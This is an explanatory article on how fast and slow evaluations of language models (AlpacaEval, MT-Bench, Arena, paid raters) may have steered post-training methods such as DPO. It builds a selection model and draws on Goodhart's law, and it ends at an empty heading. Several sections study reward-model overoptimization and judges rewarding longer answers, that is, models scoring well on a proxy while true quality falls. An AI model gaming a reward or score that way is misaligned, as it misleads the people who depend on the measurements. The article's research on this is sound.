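# How evaluation turnaround time shapes which alignment methods get developed

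## Fast and slow ways to evaluate a trained model

Evaluation turnaround time is the time between finishing training a language model and getting a usable result about its quality. Automatic scoring can take minutes, while collecting votes from people usually takes days. Alignment researchers, who work on making models follow instructions and behave as people want, rely on these results to decide which training methods to keep. If they look mostly at the fast scores, those scores may have shaped which methods they developed. Judging whether that happened requires knowing how developers train these models and what each kind of evaluation measures.

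### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. A base model does not reliably answer requests, and post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that much later work starts from. The OpenAI team turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps.

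A team of 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained it further, to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors then ranked competing model answers to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a higher number for answers that people would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its answers scored higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

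A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The usual training objective therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the assistant diverges from the fine-tuned model. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the penalised objective has a known best solution, so one can run the formula backwards and read the reward off the trained model. Write π for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ for the probability that the starting model gives to it. Then

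reward = β · log(π / π₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, makes the chance that people prefer one answer to another depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly for each pair of answers:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse)) ] )

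Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the starting model. Training amounts to fitting a classifier on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model doesn't have to generate text during training.

DPO is the best-known simple form of preference optimisation, and many variants followed. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has separate subsections on eight other methods under the heading of offline DPO. Choosing among so many similar methods requires a measurement that can distinguish them.

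### Five kinds of evaluation

The oldest kind of evaluation is the benchmark with an answer key, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU or the school mathematics problems of GSM-8K. A program compares the model's answers with the key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) called this the most common way of evaluating language models, partly because it is inexpensive and reproducible. Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher at the research institute AI2, recalled in Interconnects' *Evaluations* (March 2024) that developers used to run such tests on the same processors they had trained on, at almost no extra cost. Writing the questions can still be expensive. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 500 expert questions of the science benchmark GPQA cost over $120,000.

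Answer keys have a more serious defect for post-training, which is that nobody can write one for a task like "compose an engaging travel blog post". In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) observed that users strongly preferred assistants to the base models they were built on, yet scores on benchmarks such as MMLU barely differed between the two. Human evaluation could distinguish them, but they described it as "exceptionally slow and costly". They proposed using a language model as the judge instead. A strong model, at that time GPT-4, is prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories from writing to mathematics. GPT-4's choices agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each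 other.

The same researchers documented how such judges go wrong. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 made the same choice in only 65% of cases. When they padded 23 answers with a rephrased copy of a list already in the text, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. Later benchmarks adopted some of the remedies. For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues filtered 200,000 real user prompts down to 500 difficult ones. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 1,000 judgements per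 model.

Paid human raters compare answers following the developer's instructions, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. They may be crowd workers or more expensive specialists. Sacra's 2026 analyst profile, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, reports that the staffing company Mercor charges AI developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade model outputs.

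An arena collects votes from the public. Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023 as a university project, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) describes it as arguably the only benchmark with human evaluations across a wide range of models.

Finally, a company with a live product can run an A/B test. It gives the new model to one random group of users and the old model to another, then compares how the groups behave. Lambert listed A/B tests and paid raters among the tools that the leading open fine-tuning groups could not afford.

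### A run of AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a good example of a fast evaluation because it was designed as a development tool. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The developer has the new model answer a fixed set of 805 instructions. The software pairs each answer with a stored one from a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and sends the two in random order to a judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo. The judge returns the probability that the new model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. A model compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and the open model Mixtral 8x7B got 18.3%. Since 2024, the headline figure has included length control, a statistical correction for the judge's bias toward long answers.

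According to its documentation, AlpacaEval gives a result in under three minutes for under $10, but the documentation's table of measured speeds lists longer times. The GPT-4 judge used for the first version's leaderboard took 1,455 seconds per 1,000 comparisons, or about 20 minutes for the benchmark's 805. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo took 864 seconds per 1,000, or about 12 minutes for the benchmark. The speed depends on how many requests the judge's provider allows at once. Generating the answers takes additional time, because the basic command starts from a file of finished answers.

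### A rating on the arena

The November 2026 study *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes how voting works on Arena. A visitor writes any prompt, and the site picks two models, which answer side by side under the labels A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing either answer, calling it a draw, or rejecting both. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking.

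To get from votes to ratings, the site fits the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that underlies DPO. Each model has a score, and

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the two scores. A lead of 0.5 means that A should win about 62% of the time. Software searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, after reweighting for the fact that the site shows some pairs more often than others. It also computes a margin of error around each score. In the scheme that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own, so two models that the votes cannot separate share a rank.

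Arena lists a new model's rating only after it has collected enough votes for the rating to stabilise. Under the April 2026 rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, this takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. In early 2024, the whole site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, spread over more than 50 models, and the average model had about 8,000 votes. Even if every vote had involved the same new model, collecting 8,000 would have taken four to eight days.

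Traffic has grown a great deal since then. When it launched its paid service in September 2025, LMArena reported more than two million votes a month, or some 67,000 a day. Other counts imply closer to 16,000 a day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the arena, put the total at just over 3 million votes in April 2025, and The Next Web (2026) reported more than 10 million by late June 2026. At these rates, a model that appears in one of every fifty battles would pass 1,000 votes in about one to three days. This estimate pools votes on text, images and web pages. It is consistent with the experience of researchers who ran an arena experiment on reward models for six days.

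### What each kind takes

The table puts these figures together. Entries marked "est." combine numbers from different sources and give only an order of magnitude.

| Evaluation | Time to a result | Cost | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with answer key | Computing time only | Close to nothing per run (Interconnects, 2024); over $120,000 to write GPQA | 500 questions (GPQA) |
| MT-Bench, language-model judge | A few minutes (est.) | $10 (Li and colleagues, 2024) | 80 questions, two turns each |
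| AlpacaEval, language-model judge | Under 3 minutes; about 20 minutes with the first version's judge (AlpacaEval, 2023–24) | Under $10 | 805 comparisons |
| Arena-Hard, language-model judge | About half an hour (est.) | $20 (Li and colleagues, 2024) | 500 prompts, 1,000 judgements |
| Paid crowd workers | About 10 hours of labour, plus organisation | $300 (AlpacaEval, 2023) | 1,000 comparisons |
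| Paid experts | 50–80 hours of labour (est.) | $3,000–17,000 (est., 2026 rates) | 1,000 comparisons |
| Arena, early 2024 | Several days to weeks (est.) | "Very High" (Li and colleagues, 2024); voters unpaid | About 8,000 votes per model |
| Arena, 2025–26 | 1–3 days for a first rating (est.) | Paid service bills by volume | At least 1,000 votes |
| A/B test | As long as the company lets it run | Needs a live product | The product's users |

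The estimate for experts is based on a study by Chiang and colleagues, who asked graduate students to check arena votes. The students looked up facts as they went and needed three to five minutes for each comparison.

There is no public price list for arena evaluations, but developers clearly spend a lot on them. The Next Web reported that Arena's paid service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Customers are paying partly for delivery times fixed by contract.

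The sample sizes matter because improvements in post-training are often small. When two models are nearly equal, the margin of error on a win rate is about three percentage points either way with 1,000 votes, and about one point with 8,000. It therefore takes thousands of votes to distinguish a method that wins 51% of comparisons from one that makes no improvement.

### Speed, price and capacity

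Writers on evaluation tend to mention slowness and expense together. Li and colleagues considered live human evaluation too expensive and too time-consuming for developers to use frequently. Dubois and colleagues wrote that the arena "cannot be used for model development", and the only reason they gave was cost. Studying how turnaround time affects research requires separating it from cost, and in practice slowness and expense do not always go together.

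In AlpacaEval's measurements, two GPT-4 judges cost nearly the same, $13.60 and $13.90 per 1,000 comparisons, but one took 24 minutes and the other five hours. Automatic evaluation can also be quick and expensive. Liu and colleagues used around 80 million tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers bill) to evaluate one model, and said this made a full study of some commercial models too expensive. Human labour is faster than its reputation suggests. The 10 hours of crowd work in the table would take 16 raters working in parallel about 40 minutes. Most of the delay presumably comes from recruiting people, briefing them and checking their work, and spending more can only partly shorten these steps.

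Capacity, the number of models someone can test at once, is separate from turnaround time. Arena lets developers enter several unreleased variants together under anonymous labels, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. If such a batch takes a week, the developer gets 27 results, but none of them could influence the design of the other 26 variants. With a score that takes three minutes, the developer could evaluate 27 models one after another in under an hour and a half and use each result to guide the next attempt, as far as training time allows. Hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a model and keeping whatever raises a chosen score, needs this short turnaround, unlike testing a large batch.

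### Three claims and their rivals

The idea that fast scores have steered alignment research is made up of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One hypothesis is that researchers adopt fast evaluations because they are fast, but price, reproducibility and convenience could also explain the choice. AlpacaEval's documentation describes the benchmark as "fast, cheap, replicable", so its popularity alone cannot show which of these qualities attracted people. Lambert thought that ease of use was probably the most important factor in getting a new evaluation adopted. Cases where money is plentiful but human evaluation is still slow are more informative, such as a large company that could pay for human raters but still bases its daily decisions on an automatic score.

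Another claim is that the evaluations researchers adopt change which methods they pursue. This claim has strong rival explanations, because some methods would have spread under any evaluation. They take little compute to train, are easy to code, or need no new human data. DPO has all three advantages. It requires no text generation during training, its loss fits in a few lines of code, and Rafailov and colleagues expected users to take existing public preference datasets rather than collect their own. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF, and Lambert attributed the large number of DPO models to the method's simplicity. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, the MT-Bench paper in June and AlpacaEval in the same year, so a later rise in DPO's popularity is consistent with both explanations. A better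 test would compare methods that are equally easy to use, such as the many variants of DPO, and ask whether those with higher scores on fast evaluations were adopted more widely.

The last claim, divergence, is that the methods chosen this way differ from those that slower judgement would have chosen. It could be false even if the other two are true. Dubois and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and the arena, which is evidence against divergence, but the figure comes from 38 models of very different quality. A measure can sort strong models from weak ones without being able to sort five versions of the same model that differ only in their training loss. Li and colleagues counted the pairs among 20 leading models that each benchmark could separate with statistical confidence, and found that MT-Bench separated 23% of them and Arena-Hard 87%.

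Testing for divergence also requires a reference standard, and human judgement is an unreliable one. Chiang and colleagues found that arena voters agreed with experts in 73% to 83% of comparisons. Experts agreed with each other more often, and the researchers attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

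## Why a fast, inaccurate measure can beat a slow, accurate one, and when it fails

Suppose a team has 96 days to improve its post-training method. It can test each variant with human votes, which takes six days, or with an automatic score, which is less accurate but takes less than an hour. A simple model shows how inaccurate the automatic score can be before the team would do better using human votes.

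### A selection model

The team tries N variants and keeps the one with the best score on a proxy, a measure that stands in for the quality the team cares about, which is the target. Assume that across variants the proxy and the target follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and that the target has a standard deviation of σ. A variant that scores z standard deviations above average on the proxy is then, on average, r · z standard deviations above average on the target. The best of N proxy scores lies m(N) standard deviations above average, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This gives

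expected true gain = r · σ · m(N).

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral for m(N). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation that is easier to use, (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴.

At six days per test, the team can try 16 variants one after another, and m(16) is about 1.77. If the votes measure the target perfectly, r is 1 and the expected gain is 1.77σ. With the automatic score, the team might try 1,000 variants, about ten a day, and m(1,000) is about 3.24. The expected gain is 3.24rσ, which is larger than 1.77σ whenever r exceeds 1.77/3.24, or about 0.55. A fast score only moderately related to quality can therefore lead to a better model than a slow, perfect test.

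Much of this advantage comes from the human test handling only one variant at a time. If the team can test nine variants at once, it gets through 144 in the same 96 days, m(144) is about 2.63, and the threshold rises to about 0.81. Turnaround time is still six days, so the higher threshold is due to the added capacity.

Extra tries also bring diminishing gains. Going from 1,000 variants to 10,000 raises m(N) by about 19%, to 3.86. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps slightly more. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, found a similar trade-off in a model of drug discovery, where companies screen huge numbers of molecules with cheap laboratory tests and send a few to clinical trials. Over much of the range they examined, changing the correlation between the test and the clinical outcome by 0.1 had a larger effect on the share of selected molecules that would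 succeed than a tenfold change in the number screened. When the correlation was very low, screening more molecules barely helped. They suggested that declining correlations might help explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, although screening had become far more efficient. This remains a hypothesis, because they simulated the correlations and did not measure them in real laboratories.

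### Noisy votes and dependent tries

The thresholds of 0.55 and 0.81 assume a noiseless human test, but the three-point margin of error on 1,000 votes corresponds to a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the variants' true win rates also have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the measured win rate correlates with the true one at only 0.71. The thresholds then fall to about 0.39 and 0.57.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied this effect in 1,324 pairs of machine translation systems. Human ratings are right on average but vary a lot from sample to sample, whereas an automatic metric has a consistent bias and varies little. Some metrics picked the better translation system more reliably than human raters did when there were few ratings or the two systems were close in quality. In summarisation, however, every metric disagreed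 with the human verdict on at least about 30% of pairs, and nearly all of that error was bias, which a larger test set would not remove.

The model also assumes that the variants are independent. Ten neighbouring settings of DPO's β count as fewer than ten independent tries, and a team that tests 1,000 variants will probably have more near-duplicates than a team that tests 16. This reduces the advantage of the fast score.

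Hill-climbing increases the fast measure's advantage. Suppose the team tests variants in batches of nine and builds each batch on the winner of the previous one. It completes 16 rounds with human votes and 111 with the automatic score. If the expected gain stayed constant from round to round, the automatic score would need a correlation of only 16/111, or about 0.14, to match human votes. No method keeps improving at a constant rate for 111 rounds, so the real threshold is higher.

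### Many teams with one score

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to "frictionless reproducibility", a combination of three practices. Researchers share their data, share code that others can run unchanged, and compete on challenge problems, each with a public dataset, a fixed metric and a leaderboard. A scientist can then re-run another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something, and post the new result. Every team starts from the best method anyone has found so far, so N in the selection model becomes the number of tries by the whole field.

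The argument depends on reproducibility as well as speed. A single number that anyone can reproduce attracts competitors, lets them agree on whether a change helped, and lets newcomers check a claim without trusting its source. Human votes are poorly suited to this because nobody can rerun last month's arena votes with the same visitors and prompts. If alignment researchers had relied on slow or private human evaluation, fewer groups could have participated, and they would have taken longer to find out which published methods didn't work. The strongest form of the argument is that a somewhat biased score can produce better methods than an accurate one if hundreds of groups can use the biased score but only a few companies can afford the accurate one.

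Donoho draws on decades of experience with such challenges, not on a controlled comparison, and computing power grew enormously over the same years. He also warns that competitions do not always produce lasting knowledge. A winning entry may be a set of random tweaks that got lucky, and other researchers must review it critically to find out whether it is.

In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and huge investment in deep learning followed. Donoho thinks a different architecture with the same result could have attracted that investment, and a generation of methods could have been built on it instead. If he is right, a shared benchmark can both speed up a field and determine which family of methods it develops.

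Donoho's best examples, such as image recognition and protein structure prediction, are tasks where the organisers know the right answer. For open-ended requests to an assistant, the shared score is a proxy, so its errors affect every team that uses it.

### Correlations among similar models

Any estimate of r depends on how much the tested models differ in quality. Suppose a score equals quality plus a random error of fixed size, and its correlation with quality across a wide range of models is 0.98. This is the figure reported for length-controlled AlpacaEval and the arena, but that figure is a rank correlation, so the example is only an illustration. The error's standard deviation is then about a fifth of that of quality. Among variants of one model whose quality varies a tenth as much, the same error lowers the correlation to about 0.44, which is below even the lower of the two thresholds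 for a noiseless human test.

Researchers have observed this drop in automatic summarisation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically improved on earlier ones by 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, a metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Among pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human rankings was close to zero. ROUGE-1 was therefore almost uninformative about the small improvements researchers were using it to demonstrate.

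Including very weak or very strong systems in a comparison can make an inaccurate metric look accurate. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), a study of translation metrics, found that a single outlier among English–German systems pushed every metric's correlation with human judgments above 0.97. When *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) compared only the best few systems, correlations fell and even turned negative on two collections of summaries, but rose for several metrics on another.

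Similar models can also be easier to compare. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) found that metric scores tracked human ratings more closely than usual when the systems compared were versions of one translation model that differed only in their training settings. This is probably because such versions make similar mistakes, so the metric's errors are about the same size for each.

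### An error that repetition does not correct

Random errors average out over many prompts, but a judge that prefers long answers makes the same error every time. If method A improves quality by 0.3, and method B only makes answers longer, for which the judge adds 0.5, the judge will score B higher no matter how many prompts are used.

| Method | True improvement | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
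| B | 0 | 0.5 |

The team keeps B. Running the benchmark on ten times as many prompts only narrows the margin of error around the wrong result. A second team that re-runs the shared code also gets 0.5 for B, so reproducing the result doesn't reveal the mistake. Human voters with no preference for length might also pick B by chance after 50 votes, but with enough votes they would pick A.

A score with this flaw can still beat a slower, accurate one in the selection model. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 across variants, and the judge's bonus for length varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, then r is 0.89. Selecting among 1,000 variants with this judge brings a larger true gain than selecting among 144 with a perfect human test, but on average a fifth of the measured improvement comes from the length bonus. A fast score can therefore give developers better models and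 still steer them towards methods that human votes would not have favoured, so gains in quality are not evidence that the score and human votes favour the same methods.

### Goodhart's law

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once policymakers try to use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

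*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. One of these, regressional Goodhart, is already part of the selection model. A variant with a very high score probably benefited from a lucky error as well as high quality, so its quality is lower than the score suggests. This happens whenever r is below 1, but selection still helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this seems the easiest form to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

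Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measure leads to cases unlike those in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. With language models, longer answers may be better up to 300 words and worse beyond 1,000, and validating a judge on short answers would not reveal this.

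Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy directly. Informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not make it more informative. Method B is an example. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, such as a company that looks for whatever raises its score so it can rank high on a leaderboard.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against a proxy before results on the target get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy, both with reinforcement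 learning (PPO) and with best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n works like the selection model described earlier, with answers in place of training methods.

As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The curves followed two formulas:

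best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimising beyond that point makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using experiments with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also raised the gold score. A proxy with fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons was barely better than chance.

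If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have lagged behind the proxy score but never fallen. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as optimised answers became less and less like the reward model's training data. The experiment used a gold model in place of people, so it leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they actually want. The curves also apply only by analogy to researchers choosing among training methods, who exert less optimisation pressure than a machine optimising answers and can notice when something looks wrong.

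Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The study measured true quality by win rate as judged by GPT-4, itself a fast proxy for human judgement.

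Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support, repeating the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is also how m(N) grows for large N. They concluded that optimising a reward resembles choosing among independent normal draws with noisy information. A reward model can score any number of answers quickly, but the amount of preference data behind it limits how much those scores can improve the answers.

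### When more selection makes things worse

Whether the true result eventually falls depends on the proxy's largest errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple condition for this. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. If correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, selection helps at first and then harms. The turning point comes at roughly

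n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in spreads)²) ).

This is about 260 answers when the averages are one unit apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.3, and about seven when the standard deviations differ by 0.5. Harm can also start immediately. In an exact calculation with five possible outputs, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) found that the true reward fell from the start when selection used a proxy whose largest overestimate was for an already common output. With another proxy, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.68 before falling towards 0.10.

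*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how different kinds of scoring error affect selection as the number of candidates grows. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, the true quality of the top-scoring candidate keeps improving. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the gain may level off, or the top scorer may be no better than a random candidate. If errors are largest among the worst candidates, the top scorer can be worse than a random one. In one simulation where selection failed in this way, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

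Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers to each prompt, and the few failures were all in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, no reward model's accuracy clearly declined when it was given both the question and the answer. When given only the answer, one reward model's accuracy peaked at four candidates and had dropped by six percentage points at 256.

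They also proved that no finite set of candidates can guarantee that a score will remain reliable on a larger set, because the errors that matter may be too rare to appear in the smaller one. A flaw that affects one variant in 500 would probably not show up among the 38 models used to measure AlpacaEval's correlation with the arena, but a team that tries 1,000 variants is likely to encounter it. If the flaw inflates the score, the team may keep that variant.

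## What post-training researchers say about their choice of evaluations

Researchers who build language models have described their evaluations in essays, technical reports and interviews. These accounts are good evidence of the researchers' motives, budgets and daily routines, but weaker evidence of what they would have built with different evaluations, because no team repeated its project that way. The most detailed accounts come from groups that publish their methods, and much of their information about the largest companies is second-hand.

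### Why an evaluation catches on

In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei calls good evaluations "the objective function for AI researchers", meaning the quantity they try to maximise. Wei, who created the multilingual mathematics benchmark MGSM while at Google, thinks a key part of a team leader's job is to decide which evaluation the team should optimise. This supports the claim that evaluations influence which methods people pursue, but Wei also describes influence in the other direction, since each successful benchmark on his list became popular after a major paper announced a breakthrough on it. The school mathematics test GSM8K, for example, owes some of its standing to chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

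Wei says an evaluation that takes too much work to run "won't gain traction", even if it is otherwise good. His example is BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Some of its tests graded text the model wrote and others used the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers, so researchers needed two sets of software. It also had too many subsets, some with so many examples that they took a long time to run. Wei believes this is why BIG-Bench never caught on, although it provided a lot of information. Running time is only part of his complaint, since a faster computer would not have removed the setup work.

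Lambert wrote mostly about the cost of evaluation. In March 2024 he wrote in Interconnects that AI2 could not afford human tests of every model, and that even the $5 to $15 for each run of AlpacaEval added up. Many academic groups trained on free computing credits but had no similar credits to pay for a judge. He also noted that several evaluations were popular because someone else covered a cost. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, paid for the computing behind its Open LLM Leaderboard, and Chatbot Arena paid to run the models in exchange for votes.

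In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert explains the quick success of RewardBench, a test of reward models that he helped create. He says companies including Apple, Google and Nvidia used it because it had a specific purpose and simple code, and nothing else like it existed. He does not give waiting time as a reason in either article.

In *What is model evaluation about?*, Hugging Face's researchers advise teams to compare training variants using evaluations that run "cheaply and quickly", so that they can iterate fast. AlpacaEval's documentation also mentions speed and price together, but Hugging Face's researchers give iteration as the reason for both.

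### Speed in daily work

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face applied this advice when building SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The team tested scientific knowledge with GPQA Diamond instead of MMLU, partly because GPQA Diamond was much faster to run. For routine checks after fine-tuning, they used 2,400 of the 10,000 questions in one mathematics benchmark and 6,400 of the 590,000 in a multilingual one. In experiments on the base model, they limited most benchmarks to 1,000 questions, accepting noisier results to save time.

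One team's first fine-tuning experiments took 30 to 90 minutes on a machine with eight processors, and the team chose evaluations that would finish faster than the training. A six-day human vote would have taken about 100 times as long as the longest run. Turnaround time therefore matters more for short fine-tuning experiments than for training a large base model, which can take weeks.

The playbook also says that iteration speed is what consistently distinguishes successful teams, and gives the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. Iteration speed here means how often teams train models. The evidence is the two developers' record of frequent releases, which does not separate the effect of frequent training from the effects of talent or computing power.

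In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, a November 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Lambert said that the internal leaderboard for AI2's Tülu 3 project listed more than 1,000 models. The project post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and, by his rough account, took about four months, which works out to around eight models a day. If each had needed a six-day vote, about 50 models would have been awaiting results at any time, and the team would have had to plan new experiments without those results.

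Those votes would have been too expensive anyway. Lambert guessed that the project had spent over $50,000 on language-model judges, which also labelled its training data, and that paying people to do the same work would have cost millions. The Tülu 3 team had both reasons to use automatic scores, so it is unclear from its choice which mattered more.

Automatic evaluation has since become slower and more expensive for some models. AI2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, evaluation used 10% to 20% of the computing budget while the training procedure was being developed on a 7-billion-parameter version. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert adds that the newest tests include tasks that would take human experts hours. A thorough run of a modern set of such tests can cost more than $100,000.

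### Noise as a reason to choose a score

Researchers also want scores that stay the same when nothing has changed. Wei recommends at least 1,000 examples per evaluation because people dislike using a score that jumps around during training. In his 2026 lecture, Lambert says the real value of a good internal evaluation is its statistical power, its ability to detect small differences between training runs.

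The Olmo 3 developers measured this noise by running each benchmark three times on 14 models and averaging the standard deviations. The table shows some of their results. The last column is the standard deviation multiplied by 2.77. If two equally good models were each run once, their scores would differ by more than this about 5% of the time.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Gap needed between two single runs |
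|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.48 | 4.1 |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests, scored by a model judge | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of 10 runs | Programming | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.22 | 0.6 |

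AlpacaEval, the only benchmark here with open-ended answers, is among the noisiest. A developer using single runs could detect a one-point improvement on MATH, but only an improvement of more than three points on AlpacaEval. A team that cared equally about mathematics and open-ended answers could therefore still favour methods that improve mathematics, because it would more often recognise those improvements as real.

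AlpacaEval is not much less noisy than 1,000 human votes, even before counting any error from its limited set of prompts, but a developer can repeat it cheaply. Lambert explains in a lecture that averaging ten runs moved LiveCodeBench from the noisiest group of benchmarks to the most stable. The Olmo 3 figures do not measure a judge's consistent biases, which averaging does not remove.

Wei has a similar opinion of what he calls "model-generated evaluations". He finds them finicky but useful for quick experiments and for seeing large jumps in performance, though he would not want to risk anything on "synthetic evaluations". His wording could cover both questions written by models and answers judged by them.

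The Olmo 3 developers did not rely on the judge's score alone either. When they continued reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, its score rose by about 20 points on IFBench, another test of checkable instructions, but fell by five points on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge. They released the resulting model as an improved version.

### Overfitting to the development benchmarks

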